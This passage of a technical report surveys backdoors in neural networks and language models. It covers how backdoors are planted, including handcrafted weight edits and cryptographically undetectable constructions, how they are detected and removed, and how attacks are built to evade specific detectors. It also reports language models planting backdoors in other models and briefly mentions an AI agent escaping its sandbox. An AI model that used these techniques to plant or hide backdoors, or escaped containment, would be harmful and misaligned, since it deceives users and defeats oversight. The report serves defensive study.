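| BEEAR, an earlier removal method | 8% | 59% | 16% |
| Dummy backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% |

BEEAR's 8% came with a drop in the model's helpfulness score from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10. The dummy backdoor slightly raised Llama's scores but lowered Mistral-7B's by about half a point. Iwahana and colleagues attribute its success to the way different triggers with the same purpose shift the activations in similar directions. The cosine similarities were 0.6 or more in the middle and later layers, even when one trigger was a word and the other a style.

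These are the best results so far for removing an unknown trigger, but the defender still has to know what the attacker wanted. A dummy backdoor that inserted an insult did not reliably remove one that disabled refusals. The defender could plant and remove several dummies with different purposes, but this would take more compute and perhaps damage the model more. Iwahana and colleagues also did not test the defence against an attacker who knew about it and built a backdoor with unusual activation shifts. In both 2026 studies the backdoors came from training on poisoned text, so neither shows whether the method works on a direct weight edit.

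Many other removal methods need even more information. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) assumes the defender already knows the trigger, and the removal step in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* begins only after a detector has found it. These methods help repair a model after a scan but cannot replace it.

### Limiting what the model can reach

Engineers can also leave the backdoor in place and limit the damage it can do. They can run the model in an isolated environment that contains no passwords, block connections to all but a few approved addresses, and require a person to approve payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to undo. These measures don't depend on what the trigger is or how the attacker planted the backdoor.

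Containment works well when the harm requires access. ProjectDiscovery's poisoned model had to download a script and send out a project's keys, so blocking unapproved connections would have stopped it, and keeping the keys out of its reach would have prevented the theft. But the limits have to cover every route. A model that can read confidential files and write to a public web page can leak the files through the page. The sandbox can also fail, as one did in July 2026, when an AI agent escaped before the intrusion at Hugging Face.

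A model can do harm by giving false answers even if it has no credentials. PoisonGPT could have misinformed the hypothetical school's pupils from a computer with no network connection. A loan model could likewise approve the wrong applicant, because its output is the decision. Insecure code does nothing inside the closed environment but becomes dangerous when a programmer copies it into a product, so the company has to review the code as it would review work from a contractor it did not trust.

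## Whether edits made by hand escape known detectors

Researchers tested nearly all the detectors described so far on backdoors created by training on poisoned examples. People who build detectors expect the results to carry over to other backdoors, because a trigger that reliably takes control of a model should leave some trace. Sceptics suspect that the detectors recognise side effects of poisoned training, which an attacker can avoid by setting the weights directly.

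In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reduced each LoRA adapter to 20 numbers that describe the structure of its matrices. A simple classifier trained on these numbers separated harmless from poisoned adapters with 100% accuracy in three families of language model. That result gives little reason to expect the same accuracy on an adapter whose maker set its weights by hand instead of training them.

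In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hong, Carlini and Kurakin tested whether edits made by hand to image classifiers escape known detectors. They built backdoors into trained networks by changing the weights directly, without training on poisoned data.

### A logical AND in one neuron

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and adds another learned number called the bias. If the sum is positive, the neuron outputs it; otherwise it outputs zero. With two inputs,

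output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b).

Suppose x₁ is 1 when a certain pixel is white and 0 when it is black, and x₂ is defined the same way for a second pixel. The trained neuron has w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0 and b = 0, so it outputs x₁. An attacker changes w₂ to 1 and b to −1.5.

| x₁ | x₂ | Output before the edit | Sum after the edit | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
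| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The neuron now responds only when both pixels are white, so it acts as a logical AND. If the attacker connects it to the score for one label with a weight of 20, two white pixels raise that score by 10. A neuron with one input, a weight of −1 and a bias of 1 acts as a logical NOT. AND and NOT together can express any logical condition, so an attacker with enough spare neurons could in principle use any combination of inputs as the trigger.

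The edit also changes the neuron's output from 1 to 0 when only the first pixel is white. If the rest of the network relied on that 1, the network will make new mistakes on ordinary images. The attacker therefore needs to edit neurons that the network hardly uses.

### Building a path from idle neurons

Hong and colleagues found such neurons by setting each one's output to zero in turn and checking whether accuracy fell on a small set of images. Many image networks also contain filters, small pattern detectors that slide across the picture. The researchers could alter about 90% of these, one at a time, without losing more than 5% of accuracy.

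Some of the idle neurons responded slightly differently when the trigger was present. Hong and colleagues strengthened the weights between these neurons, layer by layer, until ordinary and triggered images produced clearly different responses. They then connected the last of these neurons to the label they wanted.

They expected four difficulties. The first was a loss of accuracy, which they limited by using idle neurons. The second was that the model's owner might erase the backdoor by fine-tuning, so they set the biases to keep the path inactive on ordinary images. In the toy neuron, every ordinary image gives a sum of −0.5 or less. Raising w₁ from 1 to 1.1 still leaves the output at zero, so gradient descent on ordinary images does not change w₁.

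The third difficulty was that large changes might stand out among the other weights, so Hong and colleagues kept the altered weights within the range already present in each layer. The fourth was that a defender might check for a known sign of a backdoor, such as filters that are inactive on ordinary images. The researchers ran that kind of check themselves, and if it removed a filter they had altered, they used a different one.

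Smaller weight changes are harder to see but easier to erase, so an attacker has to balance the two. In *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, Garg and colleagues added a backdoor to a 56-layer image classifier by training on poisoned data, not by editing weights by hand. When they moved no weight by more than 0.005, the attack succeeded 99.92% of the time and accuracy fell from 93.27% to 91.95%. With a limit of 0.002, the attack succeeded only 75.39% of the time and accuracy fell to 89.34%. They suggested that such small changes could pass for rounding errors. But Hong and colleagues point out that random noise can remove backdoors of this kind, and they made larger changes to fewer weights.

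### Handcrafted and poisoned networks compared

Hong and colleagues tested handcrafted backdoors on four sets of images (handwritten digits, house numbers, small photographs of objects, and faces) and four network architectures. The backdoors worked on at least 96% of triggered images and lowered accuracy by at most three percentage points. In one comparison, 50 sample images were enough to handcraft a backdoor, while poisoning needed at least 1,000 training examples. These results exclude triggers that did not suit a network and cases in which both methods failed, so an attacker could not count on 96% success with whatever trigger they chose.

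The researchers then applied several defences to both kinds of backdoored network.

| Defence or test | Poisoned networks | Handcrafted networks |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success after fine-tuning | 82–100% | 88–100% |
| Attack success after removing inactive filters, house numbers | 69–80% | 89–96% |
| Attack success after removing inactive filters, photographs | 93–98% | 81–90% |
| Success of triggers reconstructed from simple networks without filters | 44–97% | 13–19% |
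| Success of triggers reconstructed from networks with filters | 14–47% | 15–23% |

Fine-tuning removed neither the poisoned backdoors nor the handcrafted ones, and handcrafting gave only a small advantage. Removing inactive filters worked better against handcrafted backdoors than against poisoned ones on photographs, but worse on house numbers. Trigger reconstruction showed the clearest difference. In simple networks, it often recovered a working trigger when the backdoor was poisoned but hardly ever when it was handcrafted. In networks with filters trained on photographs, it did badly on both.

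Hong and colleagues added random noise to the weights until accuracy fell by 5%, and the handcrafted backdoors still worked at least 98% of the time. When they clipped the largest weights instead, the backdoors worked at least 86% of the time.

The attackers tested Neural Cleanse, which searches for an unusually small trigger, only on handwritten-digit networks with about 25,000 weights each. With a trigger larger than 12 by 12 pixels, Neural Cleanse flagged the networks at most 10% of the time, and the attack still had a success rate above 98%. But a patch of that size covers over 18% of the image. With an 8-by-8 patch, the attackers escaped detection completely once they accepted a success rate of 93%. Somebody who poisons training data could also choose a larger patch or a less reliable trigger, so this result shows a weakness in Neural Cleanse but doesn't show that handcrafted edits are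 harder to detect than poisoning.

The handcrafted networks also passed a check for unusual weights, because the overall distribution of weights in each layer looked much the same as in a clean network. This check is far weaker than subtracting the weights of a trusted original.

### The claim that no defence can be complete

Hong and colleagues argue that no defence will stop all backdoors of this kind. They compare a network to a compiled program written by an outside contractor. Tools can find known malicious code, but nobody expects them to find every function a clever contractor might hide. A network can also compute almost any function, and an attacker can change any of its weights by any amount. Researchers have proved that some defences work in other areas of machine learning, but those proofs assume that the attacker can make only small changes to the input.

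They also believe that for any single backdoored network, some defence would detect the backdoor. The two claims are compatible, and together they mean that the outcome depends on whether the attacker or the defender acts last. An attacker can adjust a model until it passes every detector available today. A later detector may expose the backdoor, but that won't help a user who has already acted on the model's answers.

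The analogy makes the claim plausible but doesn't prove it. Hong and colleagues cite results showing that checking a network's properties can take impractically long, and that for some networks with loops no procedure can always give an answer. These results concern the hardest cases. Similar limits apply to ordinary software, yet malware scanners catch much real malware.

The researchers recommend requiring whoever trains a model to prove cryptographically that they trained it exactly as the customer specified. They admit this is difficult, partly because training on current hardware is not exactly repeatable.

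In one of the three situations described, somebody edits a published model and uploads it again, and comparing the copy with the developer's release is enough to detect the edit. The comparison doesn't help in the other two, where the attacker is a dishonest training company or an insider.

### Attackers who know the detector

The argument depends on the attacker knowing which defence to evade. Security researchers usually assume the attacker does, since secrets leak and many detectors are public. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) built a detector for language models and then attacked it with that knowledge.

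The detector compares a fine-tuned model with its trusted original and with several harmless fine-tunes. Let D be the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights in one layer, and let x(k) be the numbers that normally enter the layer when the model reads token k. The detector calculates

z(k) = (‖D x(k)‖ − μ(k)) / s(k),

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the same measure among the harmless fine-tunes. A high z(k) means that the fine-tuning made the layer unusually sensitive to that token. Khilar's detector takes the highest value across several layers. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", it picked out "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. It named part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, which Khilar had planted in two models with fewer than 400 million weights each.

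Khilar then tried to hide the backdoors. The detector still found 12 of 14 when Khilar left the first few layers unchanged during training. But it missed all eight when Khilar left thirteen layers unchanged and then filled them with random noise of a normal size. The noise did not weaken the backdoors.

In the most direct attack, Khilar trained the model to minimise

ordinary training error + λ‖D x(trigger)‖²,

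with the second term summed over the layers that the detector examines. This penalises the very sign that the detector looks for, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The detector missed both triggers at all four strengths tested, while the attack success rate stayed at 100% and accuracy at 88%. Yet in each of these eight models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of the network. It lost first place only when the detector combined the rankings. A revised detector might catch these models, and an attacker could then adapt to the revision.

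An edit adapted to evade one detector may still be caught by others. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a language-model backdoor trained with a penalty on differences between the model's activations on triggered and ordinary text. Activation-based detectors became less accurate, but a different kind of detector still found the backdoor. Using several unrelated detectors therefore makes the attacker's task harder, especially if one is secret.

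Both of these attacks still relied on training, which limits the triggers that an attacker can plant. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* proves this for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If an attacker can train a model to recognise a trigger from a certain number of labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can learn to recognise it by repeating the training. The attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who writes the rule for recognising the trigger directly into the weights. It also assumes that the defender has examples of triggered inputs, which someone inspecting a newly downloaded model rarely has.

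### Direct edits to language models

Direct edits often fail on language models, which are much larger than the networks that Hong and colleagues edited. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tests BadEdit, the method that Li and colleagues had used with near-perfect success on older models. On news classification, it never succeeded on two of the newer models and worked best on a third, a three-billion-weight version of Llama. The failures may occur because later layers dilute an edit made in only two layers. One defence designed for malicious fine-tuning stopped the strongest attack, but another sometimes made attacks more successful. Defences built for trained backdoors can therefore work on direct edits, though not predictably.

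Tanveer had mixed results with sparse edits. Eight of the 18 models in his main series produced the complete planted output, and some of the others did so after larger changes or with a different trigger. When he rounded the weights of several edited models to imitate 4-bit storage, none produced the planted output, although some had not produced it before rounding either. Trained backdoors may survive rounding better, since 4-bit quantization barely weakened most of those that Iwahana and colleagues tested.

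Tanveer's scanner shows that a detector can catch direct edits without the original weights. It inserts rare tokens into prompts and checks whether the model responds with suspicious actions, such as downloading a file. This search does not depend on how the backdoor was planted, but the trigger must be among the tokens tried. The scanner labelled four of five edited models as backdoored and none of 17 clean ones. However, it rated the fifth edited model and all 17 clean models as suspicious, so it never cleared a model. Tanveer had also refined its rules on some of the same models, which probably inflated the score. He also did not design his edits to evade the scanner, whereas a determined attacker would.

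Such edits no longer require much expertise. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) asked five language models to plant backdoors by changing weights. The models could read the weights but not run or train the target network. All five succeeded on a small network for handwritten digits, where changing six weights was enough. Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also succeeded on a larger image classifier and on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. In one version of Qwen, it changed 0.02% of the weights so that the model classified every article containing the trigger word "flag" as sports. Accuracy on ordinary articles fell only from 94.79% to 94.50%. These results show that the edits worked, but not whether a backdoor detector would have found them.

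*Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which a language model planted backdoors in three others, the largest with about three billion weights. One run took 16.5 minutes and cost $1.74. Some edits changed whole matrices, yet the norm of a matrix, its overall size, changed by as little as 0.29% to 0.54%. That does not mean the edits themselves were so small. If an edit is at a right angle to the original matrix and has relative size r, the norm grows by a factor of

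√(1 + r²) ≈ 1 + r²/2.

Removing one direction from a matrix shrinks the norm by about the same fraction. By this calculation, the edits were about 8% to 10% of the size of the matrices they changed. A norm check could easily miss them.

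## The 2022 proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

Detectors and backdoors usually develop in turns, as when Khilar built a detector and then trained models to evade it. Such contests can't show whether a better detector would have succeeded. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a few kinds of backdoor can't be found by any practical detector, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The result depends on what the detector is allowed to examine and on the kind of model that contains the backdoor.

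### The bank and its supplier

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays a company called Snoogle to train a model. The model approves or refuses loans based on an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank tests it on applications that Snoogle has never seen and is satisfied with its accuracy. But Snoogle has planted a backdoor and secretly sells a "profile-cleaning" service, which tells customers how to change a few unimportant digits, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves their loans.

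The definitions involve three programs.

- Train is the honest training program. It takes the data and returns a classifier h, which answers 1 (approve) or −1 (refuse) for each application x.
- Backdoor is Snoogle's program. It takes the same data and returns a classifier h̃ together with a backdoor key, which Snoogle keeps.
- Activate takes an application x and the key, and returns an application x′ that is close to x but gets the opposite answer, so that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

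"Close" can mean that few entries change or that the total change is small. Activate may alter each application differently, so the trigger doesn't have to be a fixed phrase or patch. The backdoor is undetectable if nobody can tell Backdoor's classifiers from Train's.

### A guessing game

Cryptographers make "nobody can tell" precise with a game. A referee flips a coin, runs Train if it lands heads and Backdoor if it lands tails, and gives the resulting classifier to a tester. The tester knows how both programs work, but not how the coin landed or what the key is, and has to guess which program ran. The tester's advantage is the difference between two probabilities:

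| P(tester says "backdoor" when Backdoor ran) − P(tester says "backdoor" when Train ran) |.

A tester who says "backdoor" for 60% of backdoored models and 50% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.1 and wins 55% of the games. Blind guessing has an advantage of zero and wins half of them.

A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a number n, the security parameter, which might be the length of a key in bits. Snoogle can raise n to hide the backdoor better. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n, as 1/2ⁿ does. When n is 200, n³ is 8 million, but 2ⁿ is about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. When a backdoor is undetectable, cryptographers call the outputs of Train and Backdoor computationally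 indistinguishable, though a tester with unlimited time might still be able to tell them apart.

The versions of the game differ in what the tester may see. In the black-box version, the tester can only submit inputs and read the answers, while in the white-box version the tester receives every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker version in which the tester learns only averages, such as the model's accuracy, which is roughly what someone learns from a benchmark score.

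### A checksum hidden in the input

In the simplest construction, an altered application can look ordinary. Snoogle divides the model's inputs into n groups and picks a secret bit, 0 or 1, for each group. It then adds a small circuit to the network that counts the non-negative numbers in each group and checks whether the count is odd (1) or even (0). If the results match the secret bits in all n groups, the circuit overrides the model and gives the answer Snoogle wants. One further input specifies that answer.

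For example, an application might be written as twelve bits in three groups: 1101, 0100 and 1010. The groups contain three, one and two ones, so their parities are 1, 1 and 0. If the secret bits are 1, 0 and 1, the first group already matches, and changing one bit in each of the other two activates the backdoor. In general, Activate changes at most one input bit per group, plus the bit that selects the answer.

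With three groups, about one ordinary application in eight would open the backdoor by accident. With 100 groups, the chance is about one in 10³⁰, and a tester who submitted a billion applications would have less than one chance in 10²¹ of finding it.

However, anyone who reads the network can find the circuit and the secret bits. The trigger is also easy to copy. A customer who knows how Snoogle grouped the inputs can work out all the secret bits from a single altered application, then sell the same service for less. Someone who doesn't know the groups can still deduce the rule by collecting enough altered applications.

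### A signature hidden in the input

Goldwasser and colleagues prevent copying by replacing the checksum with a digital signature, the kind developers use to sign model files. Snoogle puts its public key and a circuit that checks signatures into the model, and keeps the private key as the backdoor key.

The model reads its input as three parts: w, which contains most of the applicant's data; a single bit y; and a string σ as long as a signature. The altered model is

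h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)ʸ if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

In an ordinary application, y and σ are just more data. To get a loan approved, Snoogle sets y to 0, signs (w, 0) with the private key and writes the signature into σ. The model then returns (−1)⁰ = 1, whatever the applicant's income.

The input must be large enough to hold the signature. A common type of signature has 512 bits, which would be hard to fit into a form with five fields, so the loan example is a simplification. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, and the signature could be stored in the last bit of 512 of them without anyone seeing the change.

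The functions h and h̃ give different answers only when the input contains a valid signature, so an efficient tester that found such an input would have forged a signature without the private key. No efficient tester can do that if signatures are secure. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Practically all cryptography needs them, so undetectability is guaranteed as long as any kind of cryptography is possible, as Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* puts it.

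The theorem covers every training procedure, and therefore any kind of classifier. A tester cannot find an input on which the models differ, even by choosing each query based on earlier answers. Reading all the weights doesn't help either, because the only key they contain is the public one.

But someone who reads the weights can see the added circuit. Normal training does not produce a signature checker beside the ordinary network, so an inspector who recognises one knows that the model has a backdoor and can disconnect the checker. This construction is therefore black-box undetectable but not white-box undetectable. Its designers made no effort to hide the circuit, but in an appendix they build a signature checker from four layers of simple units, so that it looks more like part of a trained network. They could not prove that this disguise works.

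### Triggers that nobody else can copy

The signature construction is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. A customer who has bought a hundred altered applications has a hundred signatures, but each is valid for only one set of data and one answer. If the customer changes the name on an application to a friend's, its signature no longer matches.

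The formal definition of non-replicability compares two people who both have the model. One can ask Snoogle to alter as many applications as they like, while the other gets no examples. Each tries to produce a new pair of similar applications that get opposite answers. The backdoor is non-replicable if the first person's chance of success is at most negligibly higher than the second's. A definition that required both people to fail would rarely be satisfied, because ordinary classifiers often have unplanned adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that get a wrong answer.

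### Random numbers with hidden stripes

If the bank specifies the architecture and the training program and then examines every weight, Snoogle can't add a circuit, but it can still choose the random numbers that training starts from. Goldwasser and colleagues exploit this in Random Fourier Features, a machine learning method in which part of the network permanently keeps its random starting weights.

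The network has one hidden layer between its input and its output. Each unit in that layer has a list of random weights g and a random number b between 0 and 1, and computes

φ(x) = cos(2π(g·x + b)).

Training determines only the final weights w₁, …, wₘ, one for each hidden unit. The classifier approves the application if w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x) is positive and refuses it if the sum is negative.

An honest trainer draws each g from the distribution N(0, I), in which every entry is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Snoogle instead picks a secret key s, a list of numbers as long as an application, and draws each g so that g·s is always very close to a half-integer such as −0.5, 0.5 or 3.5. To activate the backdoor, it adds s to the application. Each hidden unit then computes

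cos(2π(g·(x + s) + b)) = cos(2π(g·x + b) + 2π(g·s)).

If g·s is a half-integer, the added term 2π(g·s) is an odd multiple of π, which reverses the cosine's sign. Suppose three hidden units give 0.2, −0.6 and 0.1, and their final weights are 1, 2 and 1. The sum is 0.2 − 1.2 + 0.1 = −0.9, so the model refuses the loan. Adding the key changes the outputs to −0.2, 0.6 and −0.1, so the sum becomes 0.9 and the model approves the loan.

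The weights contain a pattern that is visible only along the direction of the key s. If the key has 100 nonzero entries, its length in this construction is 20. Half-integers are 1 apart, so dividing by this length puts the component of g along s in narrow stripes 1/20 = 0.05 apart. An inspector who knew the direction could plot this component for every hidden unit and see about 80 stripes between −2 and 2, where an honestly trained network would give a smooth curve. Cryptographers call the striped distribution "Gaussian pancakes".

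An inspector whose guess at the direction is wrong by two degrees sees almost no sign of the stripes. The other components add random variation of about 0.035, which blurs the stripes, only 0.05 apart, into a curve that differs from a smooth one by about 0.01%. In 100 dimensions, fewer than one direction in 10¹⁴⁰ lies within two degrees of the right one, and the inspector doesn't know which 100 inputs the key uses. Averages, variances and correlations don't help either, because they are almost the same for so many closely spaced stripes as for honest weights.

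### Continuous Learning With Errors

These numbers rule out blind guessing but not a cleverer search. For that, the proof relies on a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE). The solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a list of numbers from N(0, I) and z lies between 0 and 1. Either z is completely random, or

z = γ(y·u) + e (mod 1),

where u is a secret direction, γ is a large fixed number, e is a small random error, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The solver has to say which. Keeping only the lists y for which z is close to ½ produces the striped distribution, with γu as the key.

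Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved in 2021 that an efficient way of solving CLWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and the task is to find points close to the origin. This is easy in two dimensions, but nobody knows an efficient method in hundreds of dimensions, even for a quantum computer. The encryption and signature systems designed to withstand quantum computers depend on this problem being hard, so an efficient tester for this backdoor would threaten them.

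The theorem proves white-box undetectability, even if the tester also sees the training data and the random numbers that Snoogle used. It assumes that lattice problems are hard and that the trained model puts no application extremely close to the border between approval and refusal. Near that border, the small differences between g·s and an exact half-integer could stop the answer from flipping.

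Snoogle runs the prescribed program on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a proof that it followed the program would protect the bank only if the proof also covered those numbers. However, the trigger is easy to copy because Activate adds the same key, s, to every application. Anyone who sees one application before and after the change can subtract one version from the other to get s.

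Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the backdoor with ordinary scientific software. Their main network had 64 inputs and 1,200 hidden units, and the key changed 10 of the inputs. The backdoored network was right 68.8% of the time, against 68.4% for a clean one. Adding the key flipped 86.9% of its answers. The rest did not flip because g·s could be as much as 0.1 away from a half-integer, and the errors of 1,200 units add up. Reducing that tolerance from 0.1 to 0.001 raised the share flipped to 99.8%.

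Six comparisons of the backdoored network with a clean one found no significant difference. This is weak evidence of undetectability, since the tests were general-purpose and not designed to find stripes. Collins and colleagues argue that the tests were sensitive enough because they also found no difference between two clean networks, but that only indicates that the tests rarely give false alarms. The researchers acknowledge that the hardness results apply as the number of inputs grows, and do not show whether networks of the sizes they tried, up to 128 inputs, are secure.

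Their experiment also shows how little the key helps someone who can query the model. A random key flipped 48.9% of the answers, so someone without the real key would need about two attempts on average to turn a refusal into an approval. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) confirms that an outsider can efficiently outperform the holder of the key in this construction, a possibility the 2022 paper had not analysed. The key would still be useful to Snoogle's customers, who can't try out applications on the bank's model and need the change to work the first time.

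### A sparse direction among many

Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network again has one hidden layer with random weights that training never changes. It averages the outputs of the hidden units and approves the application if the average exceeds a threshold.

An honest trainer draws each unit's weights from N(0, I). Snoogle draws them from

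N(0, I + θvvᵀ),

where v is a secret direction of length 1 with few nonzero entries, and θ is a positive number. The matrix in brackets is the covariance, which lists how much each weight varies and how strongly each pair of weights varies together. In four dimensions, with v = (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) and θ = 0.5, the first two weights have a variance of 1.25 instead of 1 and a covariance of 0.25 instead of 0. The other two are unaffected. The component of the weights along v has a variance of 1 + θ = 1.5, and along any direction at a right angle to v the variance is still 1.

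With only four weights per unit, an inspector would notice this at once. Suppose instead the network has 10,000 inputs and 10,000 hidden units. Each input then has 10,000 weights from which the inspector can estimate their variance, and chance alone moves the estimate by about 0.014. The table shows what happens when Snoogle spreads the same θ of 0.5 equally over more inputs.

| Nonzero entries in v | Rise in variance for each affected input | Rise compared with chance variation |
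|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 35 times as large |
| 10 | 0.05 | 3.5 times as large |
| 100 | 0.005 | about a third as large |

With 100 nonzero entries, none of the affected variances stands out from the other 9,900. Checking pairs of weights doesn't help either, because each affected pair has a covariance of 0.005 and chance moves that estimate by about 0.01. An inspector who knew v would find a variance of 1.5 along it, 35 times further from the honest value than chance would explain. An inspector who didn't know v would have to find the right 100 inputs among 10,000, and there are more than 10²⁴¹ possible choices. The direction has to be sparse so that the trigger changes few inputs, but the first two rows show that a direction that is too sparse can be detected.

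Finding such a direction is the detection version of sparse principal component analysis (Sparse PCA). Its supposed hardness follows from another conjecture, about planted cliques. In a large group of people, each pair is acquainted with probability ½, and someone then secretly introduces all the members of a small subset to each other. Under the conjecture, no efficient method can tell this group from an unaltered one if the subset is much smaller than the square root of the group's size.

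To activate the backdoor, Snoogle adds λv to the application, where λ is a number larger than 1/θ. This makes the hidden units' inputs vary more, and since ReLU discards negative values, their average output rises. If the application has length 1 and is at a right angle to v, the average is about 0.40 before the change. With θ = 0.5 and λ = 3, it rises to

√(1 + 3² × 1.5) / √(2π) ≈ 1.52,

which is over any sensible threshold. This backdoor can only turn refusals into approvals, which is all that Snoogle's customers want.

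The result is weaker than the one for Fourier features. The paper only sketches the proof, and the strict definition of undetectability does not seem to hold for the numbers above. The backdoor raises the sum of the squares of all 100 million weights by 5,000, while chance moves it by about 14,000. An inspector who guessed "backdoor" whenever the sum was high would win about 57% of the games, which is far from reliable but more than a negligible advantage. The secret direction also adds little power, because a change of the same length in a random direction raises the average to about 1.26, which is probably enough for approval as well.

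### Backdoors that further training cannot change

The bank may be unable to remove a backdoor by training the model further, because Goldwasser and colleagues devised error-correcting networks that never change under gradient descent, a property they call persistence. Such a network contains three copies of the original and a final unit that takes a majority vote. If all three copies output 1, their total is 3, which is above the final unit's threshold of 1.5. Changing one weight can corrupt at most one copy, which still leaves a total of 2 and the same answer, so gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged.

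The signature backdoor usually persists without this device. The signature checker outputs "invalid" on every ordinary application, and small changes to its weights don't affect that output, so training on ordinary data produces no gradient that would change them.

The persistence guarantee covers gradient descent, but it does not hold if a bank prunes the network or adds noise to many weights at once. Anyone who reads the weights will also notice three identical copies. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box backdoors can be made persistent. Those backdoors depend on random weights that stay fixed. Training a modern deep network adjusts every layer and, as Quanta Magazine points out, might erase a pattern hidden in the starting values.

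### Certifying that a model is robust

The proofs also limit attempts to certify that a model has no adversarial examples. Suppose a training program always produces classifiers without adversarial examples, and Snoogle has an undetectable backdoor for that program. Snoogle can then slightly alter any application to its classifier to get the opposite answer. An efficient certifier that approves 99% of the honest classifiers must still approve almost exactly 99% of Snoogle's, because otherwise it could be used to win the guessing game.

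For the signature backdoor, this argument applies only to certifiers that test a model with queries, because a certifier that reads the weights can reject any model with an unexplained circuit. For the white-box backdoors, the argument would also apply to certifiers that read the weights, but only if honest training produces robust classifiers. Collins and colleagues' networks were not robust to changes as large as the key, since a random change of that size flipped about half of their answers. A certifier could therefore correctly refuse to certify any of them, clean or backdoored. The proofs are a serious obstacle to certifying robustness by testing, but they don't show that certifying it from the weights is impossible for every kind of model.

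### The authors' conclusion and what the proofs support

The theorems support a narrower claim than the one Goldwasser and three colleagues make when they conclude that "under standard cryptographic assumptions, detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". Zamir, one of the four, makes an equally broad claim in *finding vulnerabilities in machine learning*, where he says that models can be designed to be biased "in a way that is completely undetectable".

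| Construction | Models it covers | Can an inspector see it in the weights? | Can others copy the trigger? | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Any classifier whose input has room for a signature | Yes | No | One-way functions exist |
| Fourier features | One hidden layer of random cosine units | No | Yes, from one example | Lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers |
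| Random ReLU | One hidden layer of random ReLU units | Not reliably | Yes, from one example | Small planted cliques are hard to detect |

No construction in the table both applies to every classifier and stays hidden from someone who reads the weights. The conclusion is correct for a bank that only tests its model with queries. For a bank that inspects the weights, the paper shows only that detection can be impossible, and only for networks much simpler than those in common use. The paper calls this white-box result a proof of concept. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, by Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, is one later attempt to extend it.

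The existence of some undetectable backdoors is also little evidence that the ones attackers actually plant are undetectable. Microsoft's scanner found most of the poisoned models in its tests, and no theorem contradicts that result. The proofs do rule out the guarantee a bank would most like to have, that any model passing every test is clean.

None of the constructions is a small weight edit, either. Snoogle, which makes the model, adds a circuit to it or chooses all the weights of its first layer. The bank has no clean original to compare with, because the backdoored model is the only one Snoogle made for it.

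## Whether the proofs apply to models in use

The white-box proofs of 2022 cover only networks with a single hidden layer of fixed random weights. These networks are unlike the image classifiers and chatbots that people download. Since 2024 several groups have tried to extend the proofs to such models, but each has either added a condition that ordinary models don't meet or settled for something weaker than a proof that nobody can detect the backdoor.

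### Obfuscating every model

The signature backdoor of 2022 can be added to almost any classifier, but someone who reads the weights can see the signature checker. Kalavasis and colleagues hide the checker with obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that its outputs stay the same but its code is very hard to understand. In their construction, the developer trains a network normally, converts it into a circuit of simple logical operations, obfuscates the circuit, and converts the result back into a neural network.

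The proofs rely on indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two circuits of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient tester can tell their obfuscated versions apart. A clean model and a backdoored one give different outputs on some inputs, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them directly, and the proofs use a standard cryptographic argument to extend it to them.

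Suppose the backdoored model contains a 256-bit number c, and the backdoor opens when a public function G, applied to 128 bits of the input, gives c. The attacker picks a secret s and sets c = G(s). If c were random instead, almost certainly no input would open the backdoor, because G can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible numbers. The model would then behave exactly like a clean one, and obfuscation would make the two indistinguishable. If G is a good pseudorandom generator, nobody can tell G(s) from a random number, so the model with a working backdoor looks the same as the one with a random c, and therefore the same as a clean model.

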